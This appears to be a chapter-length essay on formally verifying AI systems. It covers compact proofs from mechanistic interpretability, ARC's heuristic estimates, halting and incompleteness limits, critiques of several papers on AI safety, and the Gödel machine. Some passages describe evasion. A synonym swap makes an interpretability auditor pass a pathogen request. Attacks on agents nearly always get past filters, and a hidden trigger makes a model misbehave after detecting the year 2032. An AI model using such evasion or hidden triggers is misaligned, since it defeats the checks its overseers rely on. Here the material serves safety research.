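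Training a network to be more robust can also make it less accurate. When Kaulen trained one type of image classifier to withstand changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255, it recognised 83.5 per cent of ordinary images. When trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the same type recognised only 57.2 per cent. Someone who compared the two only by the size of the changes they were trained to withstand would choose the one that makes far more mistakes on ordinary images.

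*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to the requirements of the whole system. For the drug controller, the induction makes this connection by showing why a limit on each dose keeps the patient below the limit for the whole treatment. No comparable argument connects local robustness to safe driving. If a network mistakes an image of a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness at that image guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

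## Why proofs about large trained models become too long

A verifier can show that a network gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of one picture. Claims about a language model usually have to cover far more, for example that no prompt whatsoever leads it to reveal a password. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different ten-token prompts is

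$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{46},$$

or about $10^{47}$. A computer that ran a billion of them per second would need about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years, and each further token multiplies the work by 50,000.

Running the system on every input is a *brute-force* proof, which requires no understanding of it. A shorter proof has to use something that many inputs have in common.

### Where the robot's short proof came from

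The proof about the battery robot needs just four cases because it only has to repeat the designer's reason for choosing the rule. The robot moves outward only if $b \geq d+2$, since it needs one unit for the step itself and one more for the longer way home.

Training lowers a network's error on the examples but does not record why the network works. Suppose training had produced a network of 10,000 weights that makes the same decisions as the robot's rule. It might do so because forty of its units together approximate $b - d$, but an engineer would have to discover this before using it in a proof. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out.

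### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues started a line of work that turns such discoveries into proofs with *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. In its *attention* step, a transformer takes a weighted average of what the tokens contribute, with a weight for each token, and passes on the result. These small transformers had one attention step and little else, and on average they were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

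The researchers found that the model gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies what it attended to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 12, 49, 50, 7, the number 50 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 50. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, which matters only when all four numbers are that small.

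There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Gross and colleagues compared this brute-force proof with 101 shorter ones. One of these uses the fact that attention produces an average. The researchers proved that the model is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For 12, 49, 50, 7, these include 12, 12, 50, 7 and 49, 49, 50, 7. The proof therefore needs to consider only three numbers at a time. The other hundred proofs consider only two at a time. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

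| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without a trick for adding bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof. The difference grows with the length of the input. With ten numbers instead of four, the brute-force proof would be about 170 billion times as long, and the second proof only about six times as long. But the second proof gives a weaker guarantee. It shows only that there are at most about 787,000 wrong answers, whereas the brute-force proof shows that there are about 13,000.

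The last two rows differ in how they add up the parts of the network. A proof that bounds each part separately has the same weakness as interval arithmetic, because it adds up worst cases that cannot occur together. When two parts depend on the same number, a proof can reduce this problem by moving everything that depends only on that number into one of them before finding the worst case.

### Noise and the worst case

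The tendency to attend to larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in how these models distribute attention between numbers. The rest looks like noise and has little effect in practice, but a proof must still account for it. If nobody knows how the small errors combine, the proof must allow for the worst case.

For example, suppose 10,000 small errors each shift a score by 0.01, up or down. If their directions are unrelated, most of them cancel and the total is usually around 1. If they all point the same way, the total is 100. An answer that leads by 5 points is safe in the first case, but a proof cannot guarantee it without ruling out the second.

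Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten their proofs further. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, or tables of weights. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst case for the errors, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors do not build up.

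A better explanation of a network leaves less for a proof to cover with worst-case assumptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations, and counts an explanation as better if it leads to a tighter guarantee and a proof that takes less computation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives an example. Its networks learn tasks such as combining two reorderings of five objects into one, which has 120 possible reorderings and so 14,400 pairs. For one trained network, a proof based on one explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 100 per cent, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0 per cent. The rival explanation could lead to this result without being false, if it left too much of the network's behaviour open.

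### Larger models and smaller claims

In this early work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a program could in principle derive one. It uses a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of the first with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof then goes through the layers in order. Let $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ be a limit on the description's error in one layer. If the next layer can enlarge a difference at most $K$ times and the description adds a new error of at most $e_l$, then

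$$\varepsilon_l \leq K\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l.$$

If $K = 2$ and every layer adds 0.01, the limit is about 10 after ten layers and about 10.7 million after thirty.

The researchers applied the method to a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They obtained useful limits for single layers of one type, but not for the whole model. One source of error is that several features usually affect the same unit. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total effect on a unit. By changing how they trained the crosscoder, the researchers raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in error, and to 92 per cent with about a quarter more error.

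Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked how far similar stand-ins for language models can differ from the models when someone replaces words with synonyms. The models included GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million weights. In one example, the features first indicate that a request is about growing a pathogen culture. After a small change of wording, they indicate workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

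For GPT-2, the researchers proved an upper limit on the difference in every layer, but in later layers the limit was so large that the features arguably no longer explain the model. Attacks on the stand-ins showed that the real difference grows too, so the verifier's overestimation is not the only cause. Retraining one stand-in to make it easier to verify cut the limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they stay among the strongest. The model itself is partly responsible, since replacing a single word changed its next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases.

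The verifier could not track the altered sentences through all of GPT-2's layers, so Ladner and Althoff examined each layer separately. Their results are therefore not a proof about GPT-2 as a whole. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits the inputs instead, extending findings about a single input to a bounded region around it. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proofs based on interpretability still work only on small models. Such proofs have covered single layers of real language models, but the only complete models with useful guarantees are toy models.

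Researchers can also train a model to be easier to explain. Transformer Programs are transformers with a restricted structure that lets researchers convert them into readable Python code after training. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) tested such programs on nine simple tasks and used a verifier to look for mistakes. One program failed on an input of seven 4s, although both the symbol and the length were allowed in training. Readable code helps people find and trace such failures, but training can still produce an incorrect program.

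### Estimates that can be revised

Proofs become loose because they must hold even in the worst case for anything left unexplained. A *heuristic argument* instead treats quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. The result is an estimate that a later argument can change, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever is learned later.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how such estimates could help with rare disasters. Suppose a model's output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability

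$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

It would take about $10^{18}$ random trials to see all three conditions occur at once, but only about three million to measure them separately. If someone then discovers that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimated probability of all three rises from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-12}$.

The centre, a research organisation that works on AI alignment, wants estimates derived from a network's structure. Suppose an argument from the structure suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on a hundred randomly chosen inputs. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always returns 1. The centre's method would adjust the estimate only for those hundred inputs, until someone found an explanation for their outputs that also applied to other inputs.

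### A calculation on three units

A very small network is enough to show how such an estimate works. It has two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its three units calculate

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

We want the average of $y$ without running the network. The average of $a$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ and its variance is about 0.341, and the same is true of $b$. The difference $a - b$ therefore has mean 0 and variance $0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682$, which is a standard deviation of 0.826. If we treat this difference as another bell curve, the average of $y$ is about

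$$0.399 \times 0.826 \approx 0.329.$$

The exact answer is 0.282. The estimate is too high because $a - b$ does not follow a bell curve. A quarter of the time, both inputs are negative and the difference is exactly 0. Correcting for the shape of the curve lowers the estimate to about 0.313.

Now suppose somebody notices that both units read the same input. Then $a$ and $b$ are always equal, and their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is also 0.341. The variance of $a - b$ becomes $0.341 + 0.341 - 2 \times 0.341 = 0$, so the estimate falls to the correct value, 0.

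Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to larger networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method carries averages, covariances and finer corrections from layer to layer. It works best in wide networks, where each unit adds up so many numbers that the sum roughly follows a bell curve.

They tested the method on networks with 256 units per layer and random weights. For the same amount of computing, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of random sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In one test, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with an error below 30 per cent, using as much computing as 5,695 random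 trials, which would usually not produce such an event even once.

However, these networks had not been trained, and their random weights make the small errors predictable. Training can create relationships between weights that the method misses. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 weights, intended as test cases for interpretability. One, with 432 weights, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The researchers write that they would consider it a "major research breakthrough" if an estimate based on a model's structure matched random sampling for this model, or for most of the other larger ones.

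### An average does not cover every prompt

The main objection to heuristic arguments is that they do not guarantee the model's behavior in every case. Even if the estimate of $10^{-18}$ were exactly right for random ten-token prompts, about $10^{29}$ of the $10^{47}$ possible prompts would still lead to a catastrophe. An attacker does not choose prompts at random and needs to find only one of these.

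The estimate can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues prove that the error of their method is small on average over networks with random weights, but it could still be large for a particular network. They expect that if somebody chose the weights to mislead the method, the method would need information about how they were chosen. The Alignment Research Center also does not require its method to be able to check the explanations it receives, which may be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand. Such an explanation therefore has to come from a trustworthy source, unlike a proof that Lean's kernel can check.

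An explanation of why a model performs well might leave out some of its most dangerous behaviour. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This behaviour doesn't affect the model's performance during training, so the explanation could omit it. A commenter in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that the method could reliably capture hidden plans of this kind without also explaining countless irrelevant details.

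An estimate would still be useful for many purposes. A developer who learned that a model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe could retrain it before that happened, whereas ordinary tests would probably miss the risk. Wu and colleagues hope to use such estimates during training. In a first trial, they used them to train a network with eight units per layer to imitate a larger random network. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

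### Is there a short explanation to find?

Some researchers expect long proofs to become practical. AI systems already write proofs millions of lines long, which a program can check. If crosscoders or similar tools could also explain each model, nobody would have to study it by hand. *Returning to ARC*, by the Alignment Research Center's executive director, argues that, in the history of science, surprising results of calculations have almost always turned out to have an explanation. On this view, a language model is much more complicated than anything mathematicians have explained so far, but not different in kind. The centre hopes that a computer can search for the explanation while it trains the model, and that the search will take about as much computation as the training.

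More computing power alone will not be enough. A model with 100 billion weights performs about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations on a ten-token prompt, so running all such prompts would take about $2 \times 10^{59}$ operations. To fit a budget of $10^{27}$ operations, the explanation would have to make the proof about $10^{32}$ times shorter. The proofs about the largest of four numbers that considered two numbers at a time were about 67 million times shorter than brute force, but the best of them in the table guaranteed only 70 per cent accuracy.

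There may also be a limit to how much an explanation can shorten a proof. The Alignment Research Center describes a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. Knowing this reduces the number of cases to check from $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, to 1,024. But if the circuit outputs a 1 for 49 per cent of these cases purely by chance, there is nothing more to explain, and finding the exact figure requires running all 1,024. With 60 relevant bits, about $10^{18}$ cases would remain. Nobody knows how much of a large language model's behaviour similarly has no further explanation.

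So far, the evidence from trained models favours the doubts. Gross and colleagues lost much of their guarantee on a network that only had to find the largest of four numbers, and the Alignment Research Center's methods have not yet succeeded on a model with 432 weights. These results cover only the methods people have tried, so they do not rule out a short explanation. *Returning to ARC* gives a less than even chance that finding explanations is not much harder than training, and about a 10 per cent chance that the centre will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake its researchers.

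## What undecidability and incompleteness theorems rule out

Proofs about large networks are hard because they take too much computation. For some other questions about programs, no general method of answering them exists, even with unlimited computing power. Mathematicians proved this in the 1930s, and several recent papers use their theorems to argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe.

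### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

A program *halts* if it eventually stops. A program that searches for an even number above 100 soon halts, but one that searches for an odd number divisible by 2 runs forever. The halting theorem states that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input.

Suppose a program $H$ could correctly determine whether any program halts on any input. We could then write a program $q$ that takes the text of any program $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ halts when given its own text as input. If $H$ outputs yes, $q$ loops forever. If $H$ outputs no, $q$ stops. So when $q$ runs on its own text, it loops forever if $H$ predicts that it halts, and stops if $H$ predicts that it doesn't. Either way $H$ is wrong about $q$, so no such program can exist.

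Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's paper *On Computable Numbers* (1936). Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that Turing's paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof. His machines were meant to run forever, writing out the digits of a number. He proved that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it reasonable to credit Turing, with some qualification.

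Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much more general theorem. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it returns the square of every number it receives". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

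### Sorting programs into safe and unsafe

Rice's theorem concerns only the results a program returns, but safety depends on what happens while the program runs. Kang and Kim therefore derive the limit for safety directly from the halting theorem, by the argument textbooks use to prove Rice's theorem.

Take any program $e$, and build a lift controller $L_e$ from it. The controller keeps the lift still with its doors closed while it runs $e$. If $e$ ever finishes, the controller opens the doors and starts the motor. So

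$$L_e \text{ is unsafe} \iff e \text{ halts}.$$

A procedure that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore also solve the halting problem, because we could find out whether $e$ halts by building $L_e$ and running the procedure on it. Since no procedure solves the halting problem, no procedure can correctly sort all programs.

Kang and Kim state two conditions for this argument. At least one program must be able to violate the property, since otherwise "safe" is always the right answer. Running another computation $e$ first must neither cause nor prevent the violation. A property with a deadline, such as "the lift does not move with its doors open during the first hour", fails the second condition, because $e$ may take longer than an hour. An engineer could in principle decide that property by simulating one hour for every possible sequence of button presses.

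A very good AI system cannot get around the theorem, even if it finds violations that a simple search would miss. Suppose it tries a limited number of inputs on each program and reports "unsafe" if one of them causes a violation and "safe" otherwise. Its "unsafe" reports are always right, because anyone can check them by running the program on that input. But Kang and Kim prove that it will wrongly report "safe" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If there were only finitely many such mistakes, the system could be combined with a table of them to sort all programs correctly, which the theorem rules out. The theorem leaves open how often the system would be wrong about programs that people actually write.

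### One program at a time

None of this prevents a proof about one particular program. The difference lies in the order of "there exists" and "for every". With $V$ for a procedure and $P$ for a program, the theorem states that

$$\neg\,\exists V\ \forall P:\ V \text{ gives the right answer for } P,$$

whereas it is trivially true that

$$\forall P\ \exists V:\ V \text{ gives the right answer for } P.$$

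For any single program, either a procedure that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right. We need a proof to know which, and the halting theorem does not rule out finding one. The four-case proof for the corridor robot is still valid, even though no procedure can correctly classify every program that someone might load into it.

The designer also chooses which program to build. A lift controller could be written to search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and to start the motor with the doors open if it finds one. Whether this controller is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not proved or disproved since 1742. A designer who wants to prove the controller safe can leave out the search.

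Programmers already work under this kind of restriction. Many compilers reject a program that adds a number to a word, even if the faulty line would never run. They reject some harmless programs so that they can guarantee something about every program they accept. A verifier that may answer "don't know" is likewise consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a procedure that always answers and is always right.

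A guard lets the designer avoid most questions about the learned component. The proof that the guarded robot never runs flat holds whatever the network requests, so nobody has to predict those requests. Kang and Kim point out that the designer must then prove that every route by which the system could cause harm passes through the guard. An engineer can check the routes one by one if the designer can list them all. Otherwise, the claim again covers unlimited cases and needs its own proof.

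The halting problem doesn't arise for many neural networks. An image classifier with a fixed number of layers, for example, performs the same number of operations on every picture and then stops. The problem becomes relevant when an AI agent can write and run arbitrary programs, because its behaviour may then depend on whether one of them halts.

### Machines with finite memory

The halting theorem assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. It therefore either halts within $2^n$ steps or never halts, and in principle running it for that long would show which. Safety is also decidable, by checking every state the computer can reach.

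One kilobyte is 1,024 bytes of 8 bits each, or 8,192 bits, which gives

$$2^{8192} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{2466}$$

possible states. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. If every atom were a computer that had checked a billion billion states per second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about $4 \times 10^{115}$ by now. And a kilobyte is tiny, less memory than a short email takes up.

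The reply that real machines are finite is therefore correct but of little practical use. Kang and Kim conclude that a defender is in practically the same position as with infinitely many states, since some always remain unchecked. A proof that doesn't go through the states one by one does help. The corridor robot's computer may well have a kilobyte of memory, yet the proof about the robot needed only four cases, because the cases depend on just two numbers in that memory.

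Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives two further arguments against the finite-machine reply. The first is that checking even one fixed finite system can be *PSPACE-hard*, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for the hardest of these problems. The paper's example is chess, which is finite but has about $10^{44}$ positions, far too many to search. The argument is sound for the worst case, but some facts about chess have very short proofs. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one in any possible game, because every diagonal move keeps it on the same colour.

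The second argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI system which rewrites itself could end up in any finite configuration, so a safety guarantee would have to cover them all, and no algorithm can provide one. As with the first argument, this conclusion is too strong, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a procedure for all statements but allows proofs of particular ones. The robot's proof by induction, for example, covers every battery capacity and corridor length, which is an infinite collection of finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a fixed system at a given moment.

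### Gödel's theorems and the theory behind a proof

Some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Kurt Gödel's first theorem states that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. For safety, we can derive a similar result from the previous argument. Suppose every safe program had a proof of safety in a consistent theory $T$. To classify any program, we could then alternate between two searches:

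- Try more and more inputs and steps, looking for a violation.
- Go through all possible texts in order of length, looking for a proof in $T$ that the program is safe.

Suppose every safe program had a safety proof in $T$. Then a search for unsafe behavior would eventually succeed for any unsafe program, and a search for a safety proof would eventually succeed for any safe one. Since a consistent theory never proves an unsafe program safe, running both searches would correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, which is impossible. Some safe program therefore has no safety proof in $T$.

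Gödel's second theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, gives an example of such a program. A lift controller could search through all proofs in $T$ and start the motor with the doors open if it finds a proof that $0 = 1$. If $T$ is consistent, no such proof exists and the lift is safe. But a proof in $T$ that the lift is safe would amount to a proof in $T$ that $T$ is consistent, so $T$ cannot prove the lift safe. A stronger theory can, and a designer can again make a proof possible by removing the search.

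The second theorem also affects how far anyone can trust an ordinary safety proof. The engineer has to assume that $T$ is consistent, which $T$ itself cannot prove. A stronger theory may prove it, as ordinary set theory does for the standard axioms of arithmetic, but the engineer then has to assume that the stronger theory is consistent, and so on without end.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. Little is lost, therefore, when the second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. For ordinary engineering, the theorem only means that the theory's consistency has to stay in the trusted base, where it is a much safer assumption than most others, such as the accuracy of the robot's battery gauge. The theorem causes more trouble for an agent that has to trust a successor's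 proofs, through a related result called Löb's theorem.

### Does complexity put compliant behaviour beyond proof?

Three recent papers apply theorems of this kind directly to AI safety. Their online versions do not name a journal or conference that has reviewed them, and neither do those of Gumbau Mezquita's preprint and Kang and Kim's paper. Kang and Kim's main argument about safety, however, is a standard one.

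In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) considers a record $x$ of one interaction, containing the input, the system's output and the policy the output should follow. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, but there is usually no program much shorter than the list of results that can print the results of a million coin tosses.

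Hasan assumes that compliant records are common: for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of all records of that length comply with the policy. Since few records have short descriptions, some compliant records must be very complex. Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ complies. The theorem states that for any sound theory $T$ and every sufficiently large $n$, no statement of the form

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

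has a proof in $T$.

The proof adapts a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose $T$ proved such a statement for $n$ = one billion. We could write a program that goes through all proofs in $T$ until it finds a proof of such a statement for this $n$, then prints the $x$ in the statement. If the search code takes a million bits, the whole program takes about 1,000,030, because writing down one billion adds only 30. This program would print a record that supposedly needs more than a billion bits. $T$ would therefore have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do.

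The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's practical conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. The combined statement that a record complies and is complex has no proof, but compliance alone may be easy to prove. Suppose the first bit of each record shows whether a car braked, and the policy is that it must always brake. Half of all possible records comply, so Hasan's assumption holds. A verifier can certify each compliant record by reading one bit, even if the rest of the record is a billion random bits from a camera.

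If a program can check whether any given record complies with a policy, the steps of that check prove that a compliant record complies, however complex the record is. If no program can check the policy, a fixed verifier will miss some compliant cases. This happens, for example, when the output is itself a program and the policy requires that it never halts. This limit follows from the halting theorem and does not depend on how complex the record is.

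Hasan's remedy also conflicts with the paper's conclusion. Hasan recommends that a system attach a proof of compliance to each output, so that the verifier only has to check it. But Hasan defines a verifier as something that checks such proofs, and calls a record certifiable if a proof exists. If some compliant records had no proof, the system would have nothing to attach to them.

### Finite rules and infinitely many prompts

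In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) asks whether a finite set of rules can block every prompt that an organisation's policy forbids. Assuming that prompts can be any length, Vassilev proves that infinitely many are forbidden, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt leaves it forbidden. The paper defines a checker as something that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The main theorem states that for every such checker there is a true statement that it never accepts. Vassilev concludes that any policy will let some harmful prompts through.

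This proof also relies on Chaitin's result. The true statement that the checker cannot accept is "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. But a filter only has to detect that $x$ is forbidden, and the proof does not show that a filter cannot do this.

A finite set of rules can block infinitely many prompts. For example, a lift manufacturer could offer a chatbot that follows one short rule: answer three approved questions and refuse everything else. The difficulty is that this chatbot is much less useful than one that answers freely. A filter can always block more, but then it also blocks more harmless requests, and nobody has a precise definition that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

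Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about $x$ is false. Vassilev counts this case as confirming the theorem because the checker does not accept the statement. But a checker that rejects a false statement is working correctly, so the case does not provide the true but unproved statement needed for the theorem. A length limit also makes the number of forbidden prompts finite, so a filter could in principle contain a complete list of them, though the list would be far too long to write down in practice.

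Vassilev cites better evidence that present filters are unreliable. In tests by Zou and colleagues, attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for harmful prompts that get through and to update the rules is sensible and does not depend on the theorem.

### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that five independent mathematical results show AI cannot be both safe and highly capable. The main theorems were still being checked in Lean at the time. Two of the results show how much the conclusion depends on the reasoning that follows the mathematics.

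The first theorem concerns how hard verification is. Yao assumes that the system is flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function of $m$ input bits, and that "safe" means safe on every input. For any logical formula with $m$ variables, one can then build a system that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. Verifying that this system is safe means deciding whether the formula is always true. That problem is *coNP-complete*, the counterpart of NP-complete for claims that no counterexample exists. The theorem is sound, and it closely resembles one Katz and colleagues proved for network verifiers.

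Yao infers that for powerful AI the check could take longer than the age of the universe. Unless there is a fast method for all such problems, the theorem shows that some systems are hard to verify, but it does not show that all are. A system that always chooses the same safe action is very easy to verify, even though it is flexible enough to have computed something else. Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider because capable systems and attackers look for weak points. This confuses the worst input with the worst system. An attacker may choose the worst input, but a proof of safety already covers every input. The theorem is about the system that is hardest to verify, and the developer chooses the system. The reply would be stronger if training tended to produce systems that are hard to verify, but the theorem does not show whether this happens with actual networks.

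The argument also fails when it allows for a small error rate. Yao proves that verification remains hard for error rates below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of input bits. This range shrinks as $m$ grows, so Yao is wrong to claim that a required rate of one in a billion falls within it for any sufficiently complex system. At $m = 30$, $2^{-m}$ is already slightly less than one in a billion, so the theorem does not apply to that requirement for systems with 30 or more input bits. If inputs arrive at random, failure-free tests could then support the requirement by the $3/n$ rule.

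According to the second result, safe networks have *measure zero* among all possible weight settings, so a randomly chosen network has zero probability of being safe. Yao describes a network's safety margin as a continuous function of its weights, and calls the network safe if the margin is at least $\varepsilon$. Yao claims in the proof that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always push the margin below $\varepsilon$. Continuity rules this out for any network whose margin is greater than $\varepsilon$, because small enough changes in the weights keep the margin above $\varepsilon$.

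A network with one weight shows the mistake. Let $y = wx$ for inputs from 0 to 1, and let outputs above 1 be unsafe. The unsafe outputs begin at $x = 1/w$, so for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the network is safe if

$$\frac{1}{w} - 1 \geq 0.1.$$

Every $w$ in the interval from just above 0 to 0.9 satisfies this. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems (0.372 per cent) were also safe, with a hazard below the chosen limit. If safe systems had measure zero, the experiment would almost certainly have found none.

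Even if safe networks were extremely rare, training might still find them. Networks that recognise handwritten digits are extremely rare among random settings of the weights, but training routinely finds them because it does not choose weights at random.

Yao starts from a less technical argument. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task, yet Yao argues that they would need examples covering all those rules to make the result safe. But a safety property can be much simpler than the task. Nobody wrote down how the vancomycin network should choose each dose, but the limit on the drug's concentration can be written in one line. Nobody has a comparable specification for a requirement such as "do not manipulate people". Yao's argument is stronger there, but the lack of a specification is what prevents the proof, and none of these theorems is about that.

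## Agents that must prove things about their own successors

In the cases so far, people decided which program to build and what to prove about it. A system that can rewrite its own code, or build another system to continue its work, has to make these decisions itself. It usually can't predict what its successor will do, because if it could work out every decision in advance, it would hardly need a successor that makes better ones. Any assurance therefore has to come from a general argument about how the successor makes decisions.

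### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a system that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial software has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method. A proof searcher looks for improvements, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs and rewards of actions, what the designer knows about the surroundings, and the goal. The goal $u$ is typically the expected sum of all rewards $r$ from the present time $t$ to the end of the machine's life:

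$$u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T_{\text{end}}} r(\tau)\Big].$$

The proof searcher writes candidate programs and tries to prove a *target theorem* about one of them:

$$u(\text{switch to the new program at } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{keep running the old one at } t_1).$$

The theorem specifies a time $t_1$ because searching and checking take time, and a change that would help now may be useless later. Once the searcher has a proof, a small routine checks that $t_1$ is still far enough ahead, waits until then, and hands control to the new program. The new program may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

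The searcher only needs to show which of the two utilities is higher, so it doesn't always have to calculate them. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take almost no time to carry out. He thinks it may be easy to prove that such a change is worthwhile, whatever its exact value.

### What the optimality theorem promises

The old program would continue to search for rewrites, so the value of keeping it includes the value of any better rewrite it might still find. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. This is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which assumes the axioms are consistent.

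The theorem doesn't promise that the machine will ever improve. The machine has to ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and goals it can never prove a target theorem. Engineers often adopt a change because it worked in a trial, which counts against his argument that humans could not do much without a proof either. The machine can also use a trial as evidence, but only if its axioms already contain enough information about which environments are possible or likely.

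The search may also take far too long. The machine tries proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. Schmidhuber proves that this takes at most a constant factor longer than running the best program alone. For a program of 100 bits, however, the factor is around $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If the best program needed one second, the upper limit on the search time would be more than $10^{22}$ years.

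Consistent axioms also don't guarantee a good rewrite. They are enough for a proof that something bad never happens, but a target theorem compares expected rewards, and consistent axioms can be wrong about those. If the axioms include the assumption that the corridor robot's wheels never slip, the machine might prove that it should stop keeping spare charge for the way home. The robot would then run out of charge on the first wet floor.

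### Löb's theorem

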